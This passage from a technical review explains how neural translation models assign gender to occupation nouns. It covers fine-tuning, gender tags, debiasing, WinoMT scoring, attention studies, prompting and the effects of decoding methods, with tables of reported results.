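The small set was far more effective, but the longer the model trained on it, the worse it became at translating other text. Saunders and Byrne reduced this damage in two ways. The first penalised changes to the parameters that mattered most for ordinary translation. The second kept the original model's translation, generated versions of it with different genders, and used the fine-tuned model to choose among them, with almost no loss of quality. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) repeated that approach in *First the Worst* and reported accuracy of 79.4% for German, 62.2% for Spanish and 53.1% for Hebrew. They suggest that different training settings or updates to the test may explain the lower scores.

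When Saunders and Byrne removed every occupation in WinoMT from the small set, accuracy still rose to 71.2% for German and 64.1% for Spanish, so the models had not simply memorised the right words.

However, all 388 sentences contain "his" or "her", so a model reaches the lowest loss on them by matching the noun's gender to the pronoun, regardless of which gender it would choose without one. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can teach a model to follow cues, but it provides little evidence about which gender the model still defaults to when there is no cue. Saunders and Byrne set aside the sentence "The doctor had been busy", which they expected a system to translate as masculine by convention.

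Training on equal numbers of men and women also doesn't guarantee that translations will be less stereotyped. In a similar experiment, Eluz and colleagues added the occupation words to a model's vocabulary so that it would not split them, then fine-tuned only the part that represents individual tokens. For German, the gap between the scores for men and for women fell from 9.6 points to 1.1, but the gap between people in stereotypical and non-stereotypical jobs rose from 12.5 to 21.7.

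### Gender tags

Another approach adds the speaker's gender to the source text. Vanmassenhove and colleagues put the word "MALE" or "FEMALE" before every English sentence in Europarl and trained models for ten target languages on the result. The model could then learn to translate "happy" in "I am happy" as *heureuse* after "FEMALE" and *heureux* after "MALE". For French, the BLEU score rose from 37.82 to 39.26. The gain was 1.25 points for women's sentences containing "I" and 0.66 points for men's.

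Among other languages, Italian improved slightly, but Spanish, which marks gender in much the same way, did not. Some of the French gains came from different word choices rather than better agreement, and the tagged model still got some adjectives for women wrong. The tag also describes only the speaker, so it doesn't indicate the gender of a doctor the speaker mentions.

In *Mitigating Gender Bias in English-Ukrainian Machine Translation Models*, Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica (2026) tagged 1,287 English sentences about occupations by the gender of the people mentioned. Their script searched each sentence for words such as "she", "father" or "Anne" and marked it as female, male or neutral. They fine-tuned two existing models, OPUS-MT and mBART, on the tagged sentences and their Ukrainian translations. They tested the models by putting 81 occupations into ten sentence patterns, two about a woman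 called Anne, two about a man called Tom, and six with no clear gender.

They also tried correcting the translations without changing the translation models. They gave a Ukrainian language model, Lapa, each finished translation and the gender of the source, and instructed it to put the occupation in that gender. The table shows the percentage of sentences about Anne that came out feminine.

| Sentence | Model | Unchanged | With tags | Corrected by Lapa |
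|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne is a … | OPUS-MT | 13.6 | 19.8 | 79.0 |
| Anne is a … | mBART | 42.0 | 8.6 | 82.7 |
| Anne is an experienced … | OPUS-MT | 37.0 | 4.9 | 58.0 |
| Anne is an experienced … | mBART | 58.0 | 0.0 | 70.4 |

Tagging mostly made the results worse. The decline doesn't show in overall accuracy (for OPUS-MT it rose from 76.4% to 77.6%) because the main score counts a masculine translation of a neutral sentence as correct. Ivanovs and colleagues suggest that the tags conflicted with patterns from the models' earlier training and that the fine-tuning set was too small.

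The tags may also be part of the cause, because each describes a sentence rather than a person. One training example, "What's her teacher's name?", has a female tag because of "her", but its Ukrainian translation uses a masculine word for "teacher". Such examples teach the model to combine a female tag with a masculine occupation. The script's list of male words also includes "soldier" and "carpenter", which builds a stereotype into the tags.

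Lapa's corrections worked much better, though the figures somewhat overstate their success. The annotators counted a translation as feminine if any relevant word was feminine, including some translations where the adjective had changed but the word for the occupation had not. Women in male-stereotyped jobs remained the hardest cases, with 62.9% of translations feminine for mBART and 52.9% for OPUS-MT.

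Tags can work very well when there is more data and the tags have a clearer meaning. Johnson reports that Google's Turkish-English model produced the requested gender 99% of the time when a tag specified it. But someone or something has to supply the gender. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a literature review, notes that information about speakers can be costly to obtain. For an invented doctor in an isolated sentence, the information doesn't exist. The Ukrainian script marks such a sentence as neutral, but the translations of neutral sentences still contain whatever genders the translators chose, so the model learns the proportions of those genders again.

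### Removing gender from word representations

The third approach is meant to remove the association between occupations and genders inside the model. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and tokens that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings. The differences between the embeddings of pairs such as "he" and "she" indicate which combination of numbers represents gender. Subtracting that component from the embeddings of "doctor" and "nurse" should leave the rest of their meaning intact.

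*Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) tested three methods of removing gender information from embeddings in OPUS-MT. Hard-Debiasing finds the gender component from a fixed list of word pairs. INLP trains a linear classifier to detect gender, then removes the information the classifier uses. LEACE alters the embeddings so that no linear classifier can detect gender. The researchers applied each method at the encoder's input, the decoder's input and the decoder's output, and measured accuracy on 1,584 WinoMT sentences that go against stereotypes.

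Debiasing worked best when it changed only occupations that the model stores as one token. Changing every token garbled the translations. Hard-Debiasing helped only at the encoder's input, whereas INLP and LEACE lowered accuracy there and helped in the decoder. With the best combination for each language, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 61.9% for German and from 45.6% to 48.4% for Hebrew, but only from 41.0% to 41.2% for Russian. Russian had the smallest share of occupations stored as one token, 59% compared with 83% for German. In a manual check of one Hard-Debiasing setting, 184 of the 1,584 translations had changed, and about a third of those changes corrected the gender.

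These gains are much smaller than those from Saunders and Byrne's 388 sentences, although the tests are not directly comparable. One reason is that deleting gender from "doctor" may weaken a competing influence, but it doesn't teach the model to connect the doctor with a later "she". Even perfect deletion wouldn't make the model neutral when there is no pronoun. The decoder would still have to choose between *médico* and *médica*, and would presumably rely on the general pattern in its training text, where masculine forms are more common.

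## How models weigh a pronoun against a noun's usual gender

When a sentence contains a pronoun such as "she", the model has to weigh it against the gender it already favors for the noun. With "she", the two usually agree for "nurse" but usually conflict for "doctor", and when they conflict, the translation is right only if the pronoun outweighs the model's preference.

### The WinoMT test

Most research on this conflict uses WinoMT, the test set on which Saunders and Byrne measured the effect of their 388 sentences. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) introduced it in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. They combined two English test sets for software that works out whom a pronoun refers to. Each sentence mentions two people by occupation or role, and a pronoun refers to one of them. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" means the doctor, so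 a Spanish translation should say *la doctora*. The sentence doesn't give the nurse's gender, and the test doesn't score it.

Of the 3,888 sentences, 1,826 have a masculine pronoun, 1,822 a feminine one and 240 a neutral one. Most of them (3,168) are divided into two halves. In the stereotypical half, the pronoun matches the gender more common in the person's job according to US labour statistics, as in "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because she was helpful". The anti-stereotypical half has the same sentences with the other pronoun, so the housekeeper is "he".

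The scoring is automatic and needs no reference translations. A program called fast_align matches the words of the English sentence to those of the translation, pairing "doctor" with *doctora*, for example. A morphological analyser, which works out a word's grammatical features from its form, then determines the gender of the translated noun, and a script compares it with the pronoun's. To check this method, Stanovsky and colleagues had native speakers label a sample of 100 translations for each system and language. The automatic labels agreed with the human ones 87% of the time on average, close to the 90% agreement between annotators.

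Some of the errors are systematic. The French and Italian article *l'* doesn't show gender, and the Hebrew words for a male and a female baker look identical in ordinary spelling. Other nouns, such as the Spanish *sastre* ("tailor"), have no separate feminine form. Italian has a similar problem with a male housekeeper, because changing *la governante* to *il governante* gives a word that normally means a ruler. A good translation needs a different noun.

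A few of the English sentences are also ambiguous. In "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because she won the lottery", the official answer is that the mechanic won, but a reader could just as easily think the clerk did. Such cases seem uncommon, since people agree on about 95% of the pronouns.

### Scoring pairs of sentences

Plain accuracy counts a translation as correct whether the system used the pronoun or its default gender for the noun happened to match. A system that translated every nurse into Italian as a woman would get all the "she" sentences about nurses right and all the "he" sentences wrong. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be 50% even though the pronoun had no effect. A system that gave every job its stereotyped gender would score 100% on the stereotypical half of WinoMT and 0% on the other half.

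Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, proposed a stricter measure called minimal pair accuracy. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the pronoun, and the system gets credit only if it translates the noun correctly in both:

$$\text{minimal pair accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs with both versions right}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

In "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", the correct Italian translation of "the librarian" is *la bibliotecaria*. If "he" replaces "she", the correct translation is *il bibliotecario*. A system that always gives a noun the same gender scores zero.

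The 2025 study applied this measure to three encoder-decoder models translating into Italian. OPUS-MT translates only from English into Italian, NLLB-200 covers 200 languages, and mBART is a multilingual model first trained to reconstruct damaged text. In 2026, Manna and colleagues added three decoder-only models with 7 billion parameters each. Llama 2 is a general language model. TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on text in several languages, including parallel text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase instruction-tuned on translation tasks.

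All figures in the table are percentages. The last column gives the share of pairs with exactly one correct version, which is the sum of the accuracies for the two halves minus twice the minimal pair accuracy.

| Model | All sentences | Men | Women | Stereotypical half | Anti-stereotypical half | Both versions right | Only one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 42.6 | 70.1 | 20.6 | 55.7 | 34.2 | 6.1 | 78 |
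| NLLB-200 | 57.0 | 79.6 | 41.8 | 74.9 | 47.3 | 30.2 | 62 |
| mBART | 60.9 | 83.2 | 46.5 | 76.6 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 54 |
| Llama 2 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 23.3 | 64.8 | 40.1 | 13.1 | 79 |
| TowerBase | 47.4 | 78.4 | 22.6 | 65.2 | 36.6 | 12.3 | 77 |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6 | 72.9 | 52.0 | 75.9 | 49.7 | 36.7 | 52 |

The overall scores slightly understate accuracy. They match the separate scores for men and women only if all 240 sentences with neutral pronouns count as errors, so even a perfect system would score about 94%.

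Every model did better with men than with women, and better when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. Llama 2 got nearly half of all sentences right, but it got both sentences right in only 13.1% of the minimal pairs. In most of the other pairs it got one sentence right, as would happen if it always gave each noun the same gender. mBART did slightly better than the larger TowerInstruct on overall and minimal pair accuracy.

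Jobs that people associate with women made up 82% of OPUS-MT's correct pairs, 69% of NLLB-200's and 62% of mBART's. All three models produced both forms of "librarian", but none produced *la meccanica* for a female mechanic. Llama 2 and TowerBase had a similar imbalance (73% and 77%), whereas TowerInstruct's correct pairs were almost evenly divided.

Each kind of job makes up half of the pairs, so we can convert these shares into success rates. mBART got about 48% of the pairs right for jobs associated with women and 29% for jobs associated with men, while TowerInstruct got about 37% and 36%. TowerInstruct was therefore better than mBART at the harder task of producing both male and female forms for jobs associated with men, such as mechanic, even though it got fewer pairs right overall.

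### The preference when there is no cue

Low minimal pair accuracy could mean that a model makes little use of pronouns, that its prior preference outweighs them, or both. To measure the preference directly, Manna and colleagues ran the test with "they" described earlier on WinoMT sentences such as "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair". Either gender is acceptable here, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) also accepts both in WinoMT sentences with "they". Manna and colleagues' measure, Prior Bias, is the split between masculine and feminine translations, excluding those where the analyser found no gender.

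The masculine share was 85.3% for Llama 2, 85.6% for TowerBase and 75.2% for TowerInstruct. About half of the jobs in WinoMT are associated with women, so a model that only followed stereotypes would have a masculine share near 50%. The masculine default must therefore be affecting many of the jobs associated with women. The researchers didn't run this test on the three encoder-decoder models.

In *A Tale of Pronouns*, Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2023) examined how Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google, translated WinoMT's 240 neutral sentences into Spanish. Among the 173 translations in which they could find the noun, 54% were masculine and 9% feminine, and the method could not identify the gender of the rest. That is about six masculine forms for every feminine one, similar to Llama 2's ratio in Italian.

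An example with invented numbers shows how a preference and a cue might combine. Suppose that without a cue, the model gives *bibliotecaria* a probability of 70% and *meccanica* 1%. Suppose also that "she" multiplies the odds of a feminine form by 20 and "he" divides them by 20.

| Noun | Feminine, no cue | Feminine, with "she" | Feminine, with "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| librarian | 70% | 98% | 10% |
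| mechanic | 1% | 17% | 0.05% |

If the system outputs the more probable form, it gets both librarians right but translates both mechanics as men. The pronoun has the same effect on the odds in each case, but for the mechanic it isn't enough to change the output. Manna and colleagues concluded in 2025 that models ignore the available cues in most cases. Their results also fit a model that uses every cue too weakly, and telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the probabilities.

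Stanovsky and colleagues found that a second cue can help the pronoun outweigh a noun's usual gender. They put "handsome" before nouns for men and "pretty" before nouns for women, as in "the pretty doctor". Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian. The pronoun already showed the person's gender, so the adjectives added only a stereotype.

### Attention to the pronoun

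Manna and colleagues also examined the models' attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each of the other words in the text when it represents a word. A model has many layers, each with several attention heads. Each head calculates its own weights, which add up to 1. If "librarian" gets its gender from "she", some head should give "she" a large weight when the model processes the noun.

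For the encoder-decoder models, the 2025 study measured how much attention weight the encoder gave the pronoun when representing the English noun. The sentences averaged about 13 words, so an even distribution would give each word about 0.08. One attention head in OPUS-MT's second layer gave the pronoun clearly more than that, and NLLB-200 and mBART each had at least two such heads in deeper layers.

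The decoder-only models read from left to right, so their representation of an English noun can't include a pronoun that comes later. The 2026 study therefore used a different method for them, measuring attention as the model generates the Italian noun and its article, when the whole English sentence is available. The strongest weights were in the middle layers, 8 to 20 of 32. In layer 15, one head's average weight on feminine pronouns was 0.11 in Llama 2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Another head's average rose from 0.12 in Llama 2 to 0.16 in TowerBase and stayed there in TowerInstruct. When the models translated the other person in the sentence, these heads gave the pronoun a weight of at most 0.04, so they seem to respond to the pronoun mainly when it matters for the noun being translated.

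Feminine pronouns generally received stronger and more concentrated attention than masculine ones. Manna and colleagues attribute this to the masculine default. A model that would write *il bibliotecario* anyway hardly needs "he", but it needs "she" to write *la bibliotecaria*. They add that feminine cues may also stand out because they are rarer in training text.

The researchers analysed only pairs that the model had translated correctly, and most of those concern jobs associated with women. In the 2025 data, "she" therefore appears mainly with nouns that fit the stereotype, such as "librarian", while "he" appears mainly in sentences that go against it. Some of the difference between the pronouns may come from this difference in context. The analysis also does not compare these sentences with ones where the model got the gender wrong.

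Attention weights are correlational evidence. A large weight on "she" shows that a head drew on the pronoun, but the gender of the translated noun may depend on something else. A causal test, such as activation patching, would change the model's internal values and observe the output. In activation patching, researchers run the "he" sentence but insert values recorded from the "she" sentence. If changing one head's values turns *il bibliotecario* into *la bibliotecaria*, that head affects the choice of gender.

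*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies activation patching to pronouns in English, but not to translation. It also lists the pronoun each model prefers for an occupation without context, and these preferences differ widely. For twelve occupations from "accountant" to "chef", the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model preferred "she" for all but "carpenter", and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model preferred "they" for all but "cashier". Most of the other models usually preferred "he".

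Attanasio and colleagues used another method, integrated gradients, which estimates how much each English word contributed to the choice of a translated word. They report that the pronoun contributed about 14% less when Flan-T5 and a similar model, mT0, mistranslated women's jobs than when they translated them correctly, with no such pattern for men. However, the caption of their results table implies the opposite direction, so this is weak support for the idea that errors come from giving the pronoun too little weight.

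### Why instruction tuning helped

TowerBase gave the pronoun more attention than Llama 2 did, but its translations were no more accurate on gender. Instruction tuning changed attention only a little, but accuracy for women rose from 22.6% to 52.0% and minimal pair accuracy tripled.

Manna and colleagues suggest that the model learned to detect the cue during translation training and to act on it during instruction tuning. They cite earlier research in which late stages of training amplified signals a model had already learned. The invented odds above suggest a slightly different explanation. Translation training may have raised the probability of feminine forms without making them the most probable. Instruction tuning may then have weakened the masculine preference enough for many feminine forms to become the most probable.

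The prompt could also have affected the results. All three models received the same instruction, without examples, in the format used to tune TowerInstruct. The other two models had never been trained on a fixed format.

Instruction tuning doesn't always help. In *The power of Prompts*, Sant, Escolano and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 with its chat version, which Meta had tuned to follow instructions and match human preferences. With similar prompts, Llama 2's accuracy on WinoMT was 53.1% for Spanish and 48.0% for Catalan, and the chat version's was 53.3% and 46.4%. Attanasio and colleagues found that two other instruction-tuned models, GPT-3.5 and mT0, got only 55.2% and 52.5% in Spanish, while Flan-T5 got 65.1%. TowerInstruct's tuning concentrated on translation, which may be the important difference, but Manna and colleagues could not identify which part of the tuning caused the improvement.

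While accuracy for women improved, accuracy for men fell from 78.4% in TowerBase to 72.9% in TowerInstruct. The loss was larger for men in jobs associated with women (64.7% to 58.4%) than for men in jobs associated with men (88.5% to 86.5%). The gain for women was more than five times the loss for men, although Manna and colleagues call the change a redistribution. Minimal pair accuracy also tripled, which would not have happened if the model had simply written more feminine forms regardless of the pronoun.

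Part of the loss may come from the scoring. The analyser found no gender in 9.4% of Llama 2's translations, 10.3% of TowerBase's and 12.8% of TowerInstruct's, and WinoMT counts these as errors. If TowerInstruct's extra failures were spread evenly over the sentences, they would explain almost half of the drop for men. According to the researchers, the main conclusions would hold even if every translation without a detected gender were correct. The results cover only Italian and decoder-only models of a single size, so they can't show how instruction tuning affects much larger models or other target languages.

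### Prompting a model to use the pronoun

Researchers had earlier tried to get the same improvement by changing the prompt. Sant and colleagues gave the chat version of Llama 2 five sample translations before each WinoMT sentence and varied what the samples contained. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Sample translations in the prompt | Catalan | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 46.4 | 53.3 |
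| Sentences from another gender test | 46.9 | 49.9 |
| The same, plus an explanation of gender bias | 46.9 | 50.6 |
| Invented sentences with more women and fewer stereotypes | 46.6 | 49.8 |
| The same, with detailed reasoning | 55.2 | 60.6 |
| The same, with short reasoning | 58.8 | 65.0 |

The large gains came only when the better examples also worked through the steps needed to find the person's gender before giving the translation. Better examples alone didn't help, and neither did telling the model about gender bias. Working through the steps is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The steps may help by putting the person's gender into the text before the model translates the noun.

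The scores improved for both men and women, so the prompt did more than replace masculine forms with feminine ones. It slightly reduced the quality of ordinary translations, by 0.2 to 2.5 BLEU points. Sant and colleagues chose the prompt by trial and error on WinoMT itself, which could have inflated the gain, but the prompt also reduced bias on two other test sets.

Attanasio and colleagues did improve accuracy with examples alone. They selected four WinoMT sentences in which the pronoun had contributed least to Flan-T5's choice of noun, translated them by hand and added them to the prompt. Accuracy in Spanish rose from 65.1% to 72.2%, compared with 68.9% for randomly chosen examples. Accuracy in German rose by only about two points. Their examples came from the test set and had the same structure as the sentences being scored, which may explain part of the difference from Sant and colleagues'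 result.

### Tests of stronger models

In *Gender Bias Evaluation in English-Portuguese Automated Translation Outputs*, Xu and Mendes (2026) tested four widely used systems on 120 anti-stereotypical WinoMT sentences, half about men and half about women. They checked the European Portuguese translations by hand, which avoids the errors of automatic scoring. Google Translate gave the noun the right gender in 67.5% of cases, DeepL in 58.3%, ChatGPT-4o in 55.0% and DeepSeek-V3 in 51.7%. Across the four systems, nouns for women were much less likely to have the right gender.

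DeepSeek-V3 kept the pronoun's gender in 96.7% of its translations, far more often than it got the noun right, so it could translate "she" as *ela* while using a masculine noun for the mechanic. A system can translate "she" as *ela* without knowing which person is meant, but to choose *a mecânica* it has to link the pronoun to the mechanic. Xu and Mendes nevertheless treat a correct pronoun as evidence that the system has worked out whom the pronoun refers to.

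The sentences also included a second person with no gender cue. The four systems gave this person the stereotyped gender in 72.5% to 88.3% of cases and used the masculine in 54% to 66%. Their masculine preference was weaker than Llama 2's, but the gendered pronoun elsewhere in the sentence may have influenced the choice. With only 120 sentences, small differences between the systems mean little, and all four are older than the leading models of late 2026.

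A cue on the noun itself should be easier to use, because the model doesn't have to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Kappl (2025), in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, tested this with 288 German sentences in which the noun shows the person's gender, such as *die Managerin* (female manager). GPT-4o-mini translated 95.8% of the nouns into Spanish with the right gender and 75.5% into Italian, better than any of the five commercial translation systems tested. Google Translate scored 66.8% and 52.0% respectively, and in one case turned *die Managerin* into the masculine *el gerente*. Alignment failures probably lowered all the scores.

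WinoMT may also make the problem look more common than it is in ordinary text, because half of its paired sentences contradict a stereotype by design. Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that its artificial sentences may introduce their own biases.

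## How a single output turns a leaning into a fixed gender

A model that only leans towards the masculine for a noun can still produce the masculine every time because of decoding, the step that turns the model's probabilities into one sentence. Suppose a model translating "The doctor arrived tired" into Spanish gives the article *El* a probability of 70% and *La* 30%. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.) The decoding method determines how often the translation makes the doctor a woman.

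### Greedy search, beam search and sampling

Greedy search takes the most probable token at each position, so it chooses *El*, then *médico*, *llegó* and *cansado*. Every user who enters the sentence gets a male doctor, even though the model gave *La* a probability of 30%.

Beam search keeps several unfinished translations at once, adds a token to each, and discards all but the most probable. The number it keeps is the beam width, and a width of 1 is the same as greedy search. Suppose that *El* is followed by *médico* 60% of the time and *doctor* 40%, while *La* is followed equally often by *médica* and *doctora*. The four possible beginnings then have these probabilities:

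| Beginning | Probability |
|---|---|
| El médico | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 |
| El doctor | 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28 |
| La médica | 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 |
| La doctora | 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 |

With a width of 2, beam search keeps the two masculine beginnings and drops both feminine ones at the second word. With a width of 4, it keeps all four but still returns *El médico* unless later words change the ranking.

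Beam search looks for the most probable sentence, which may not have the most probable gender. For example, a model translating "the doctor" into Spanish might give *La* a probability of 55% and *El* 45%. If the 55% were split equally between *La médica* and *La doctora*, each would have 27.5%. If *médico* followed *El* 90% of the time, *El médico* would have 40.5%. The search would then return the masculine translation, even though a feminine one was slightly more probable overall.

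Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so it produces *El* about seven times in ten and *La* about three. It also draws the later words at random, but they mostly have to agree with the gender of the article. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the 70% for *El* becomes about 84%, and as the temperature approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy search.

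The less probable gender often appears further down a beam search's list of candidate translations. Saunders and colleagues tested this on WinoMT, a test set in which a pronoun reveals the person's gender. They returned the candidate whose noun best matched the pronoun, rather than the most probable candidate. They also tried a second search that could change only the gendered words of the first translation, such as *el* to *la* and *médico* to *médica*. The table shows accuracy in percent.

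| Translation returned | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable, beam width 4 | 60.1 | 47.8 | 47.5 |
| Most probable, beam width 20 | 59.0 | 46.4 | 46.8 |
| Best gender match among 4 | 66.5 | 53.9 | 52.0 |
| Best gender match among 20 | 74.3 | 63.5 | 59.3 |
| Best gender match among 20, after the second search | 84.2 | 66.3 | 65.3 |

A wider beam alone slightly reduced accuracy. The gains came from choosing differently among the candidates, so the models had often produced a correctly gendered translation but ranked it too low. The matching in the table used WinoMT's own labels for the correct gender. When a program had to work out the gender from the English, the accuracies in the last row fell only to 81.8%, 63.5% and 62.8%. The method can't help with "The doctor arrived tired" because that sentence has no pronoun to match.

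*Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation* (Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) compared beam search of width 5 with greedy search on simple sentences such as "That physician is a funny lady!" With greedy search, accuracy for women in jobs associated with men rose from 41.7% to 42.8% in Spanish and fell from 31.6% to 29.7% in German. The largest change was in German for women in jobs associated with women, where accuracy fell from 57.5% to 51.5%.

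Other ways of speeding up translation did more damage. Combining greedy search with a simplified decoder and less precise parameters lowered accuracy for women in jobs associated with men to 29.5% in Spanish and 14.8% in German. The German figure halved, while the BLEU score for ordinary text fell only from 27.2 to 24.7.

### Who is affected by the errors

Sampling makes more mistakes than search, as the earlier arithmetic showed, though it may seem fairer because some of its translations are feminine. The two methods also distribute their errors differently. The table shows the expected errors for 100 doctors, 30 of them women.

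| Feminine translations | Women mistranslated | Men mistranslated | All errors | Risk for each woman | Risk for each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30 | 0 | 30 | 100% | 0% |
| 30% of the time | 21 | 21 | 42 | 70% | 30% |
| 50% of the time | 15 | 35 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Always | 0 | 70 | 70 | 0% | 100% |

Sampling at 30% produces as many errors for women as for men, but because there are fewer women, each woman is still more than twice as likely as each man to be given the wrong gender. Only a coin toss gives everyone the same risk, and it is wrong half the time.

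In general, if *w* is the share of women and *q* is the probability of choosing the feminine, the error rate is

$$E(q) = w(1-q) + (1-w)q = w + (1-2w)q$$

When women are a minority, 1 − 2*w* is positive, so raising *q* adds errors and the error rate is lowest at *q* = 0. When they are a majority, it is lowest at *q* = 1. The most accurate single guess therefore makes all its errors on the smaller group, however small the difference in size. If 49% of the people in an occupation were women, always using the masculine would give the wrong gender for every woman and no man. Its error rate would be 49%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

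Sampling has a practical disadvantage too. If a system translates three sentences about the same doctor separately, each with a 70% chance of one gender and a 30% chance of the other, the chance that all three match is 0.7³ + 0.3³, or 37%. In the other 63% of cases, the doctor changes gender partway through the text. Search at least produces the same gender each time for the same sentence. Only a system that returns several translations can avoid guessing.

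### What experiments with search and sampling found

Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) ran an early experiment on this question in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*. They translated from German into English, so the gender appeared in pronouns rather than nouns. For each English pronoun, they measured recall, the share of its occurrences in the human translations that the system reproduced. Recall for "she" was 0.35 with sampling and 0.04 with beam search, and recall for "her" was 0.33 with sampling and 0.02 with beam search. Beam search also replaced female pronouns with male ones more often than sampling did, and it never did the reverse.

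These figures probably exaggerate the effect of search, because the two systems had different amounts of training. Sampling produces worse translations than search, and with a fully trained model it scored only 16.2 BLEU, about 14 points lower. To compare the methods at equal quality, Roberts and colleagues sampled from the fully trained model but ran beam search on a model trained for a single pass over a third of the data. A model with so little training may not have learned when to use a less common word such as "she", whatever the decoding method.

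Their comparisons using fully trained models are cleaner. Both a lower temperature and beam search moved the output towards whichever gender was more common in the training text. The masculine was more common for German-English and French-English translation. The feminine was apparently more common for English-German, because the researchers counted every *sie* as female, although the word also means "they" and, with a capital letter, the polite "you". For most nouns for people, the more common form, and so the one search favours, is masculine.

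A later Google study, *To Diverge or Not to Diverge* (Luo, Cherry and Foster, 2024), found the same kind of exaggeration in sentence structure when it compared human and machine translations of English sentences into French, German and Chinese. In one French comparison, human translators kept the English structure in 37.9% of cases and beam search in 44.7%. Sampling from the same models kept it less often than the human translators did, so the models had learned to vary the structure and beam search had removed some of that variety. The exaggeration was greatest for structures that accounted for 40% to 50% of the translations.

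If gender behaves in a similar way, search should matter most when the model is nearly undecided about a noun's gender. If the model makes a noun masculine 55% of the time, search can remove the 45% of translations that are feminine, compared with only 2% for a noun it makes masculine 98% of the time. Many occupations for which the model has only a moderate preference would then almost always get one gender. The analogy is imperfect because beam search also increased literal structures that were rare in human translations, which a simple preference for the majority would not do.

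### When samples are one-sided too

If search were the only cause of a fixed gender, sampling would produce many feminine translations. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* tested this by sampling 128 translations of each English sentence with OPUS-MT and M2M100, a model that translates directly between any two of 100 languages. The sentences came from WinoMT, in versions with "he", "she" and "they".

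They measured the variety among the samples with gender entropy. A program determines the gender of the translated noun in each sample. If *p_g* is the share of samples with gender *g*, the gender entropy is

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g$$

The score is 0 when all 128 samples have the same gender and 0.69 when they are split equally between masculine and feminine. It does not show which gender is more common, so 128 feminine translations of "mechanic" score the same as 128 masculine ones.

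A good model should have low entropy when a pronoun reveals the gender and high entropy when the gender is open. The study therefore compares the two with what it calls relative entropy (a different quantity from the one that usually has this name in statistics):

$$\Delta H = \frac{H_{\text{cue}} - H_{\text{they}}}{\frac{1}{2}\left(H_{\text{cue}} + H_{\text{they}}\right)}$$

A negative value is desirable, because it means that the samples vary more when the source is ambiguous.

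One test sentence was "The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair." Even with sampling, OPUS-MT produced only masculine nouns for "mechanic" in Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian. The result was the same with "he" in place of "they". With "she", the noun was feminine in 43 of the 128 Spanish samples and 72 of the Ukrainian ones. The French samples contained both genders, and the Russian ones were still all masculine.

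The model leans toward a male mechanic. "He" fits that leaning and "they" does not counter it, so the samples agreed in both cases, even though "they" leaves the gender open. "She" conflicts with the leaning, so the samples were divided even though the pronoun specifies the gender.

The averages over the whole test set show the same problem. The table also includes sentence entropy, a measure that compares whole translations and rises as they become less alike. "Debiased" means the researchers applied Hard-Debiasing, the method described earlier that removes gender from the representations of occupation words.

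| Target | Model | Gender entropy, "he" or "she" | Gender entropy, "they" | Relative gender entropy | Sentence entropy, "he" or "she" | Sentence entropy, "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | OPUS-MT | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| Spanish | OPUS-MT, debiased | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Spanish | M2M100 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 1.79 | 1.45 |
| French | OPUS-MT | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 1.79 | 1.43 |
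| French | OPUS-MT, debiased | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.08 |
| French | M2M100 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 3.22 | 2.78 |
| Ukrainian | OPUS-MT | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.96 | 2.16 |
| Ukrainian | OPUS-MT, debiased | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 1.98 | 2.15 |
| Ukrainian | M2M100 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 2.05 | 2.28 |
| Russian | OPUS-MT | 0.12 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Russian | OPUS-MT, debiased | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
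| Russian | M2M100 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.83 | 2.29 |

The relative values here use the formula above. The study's own figures are smaller because they divide by the first entropy alone, but their signs are the same except where rounding matters, and none is negative for gender entropy. In all four languages, the models varied the noun's gender less when the English didn't specify it.

Sentence entropy gives a more favourable result for Ukrainian and Russian, where it was usually higher with "they". The researchers base their main conclusions on this measure, partly because it also detects gender outside the noun. In Russian, for example, OPUS-MT translated "The courier thanked" with a masculine noun every time but varied the gender of the verb, which gender entropy does not measure. However, sentence entropy can also rise because of wording differences unrelated to gender. Gender entropy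 is low for Russian partly because some masculine occupation nouns are also the normal word for a woman.

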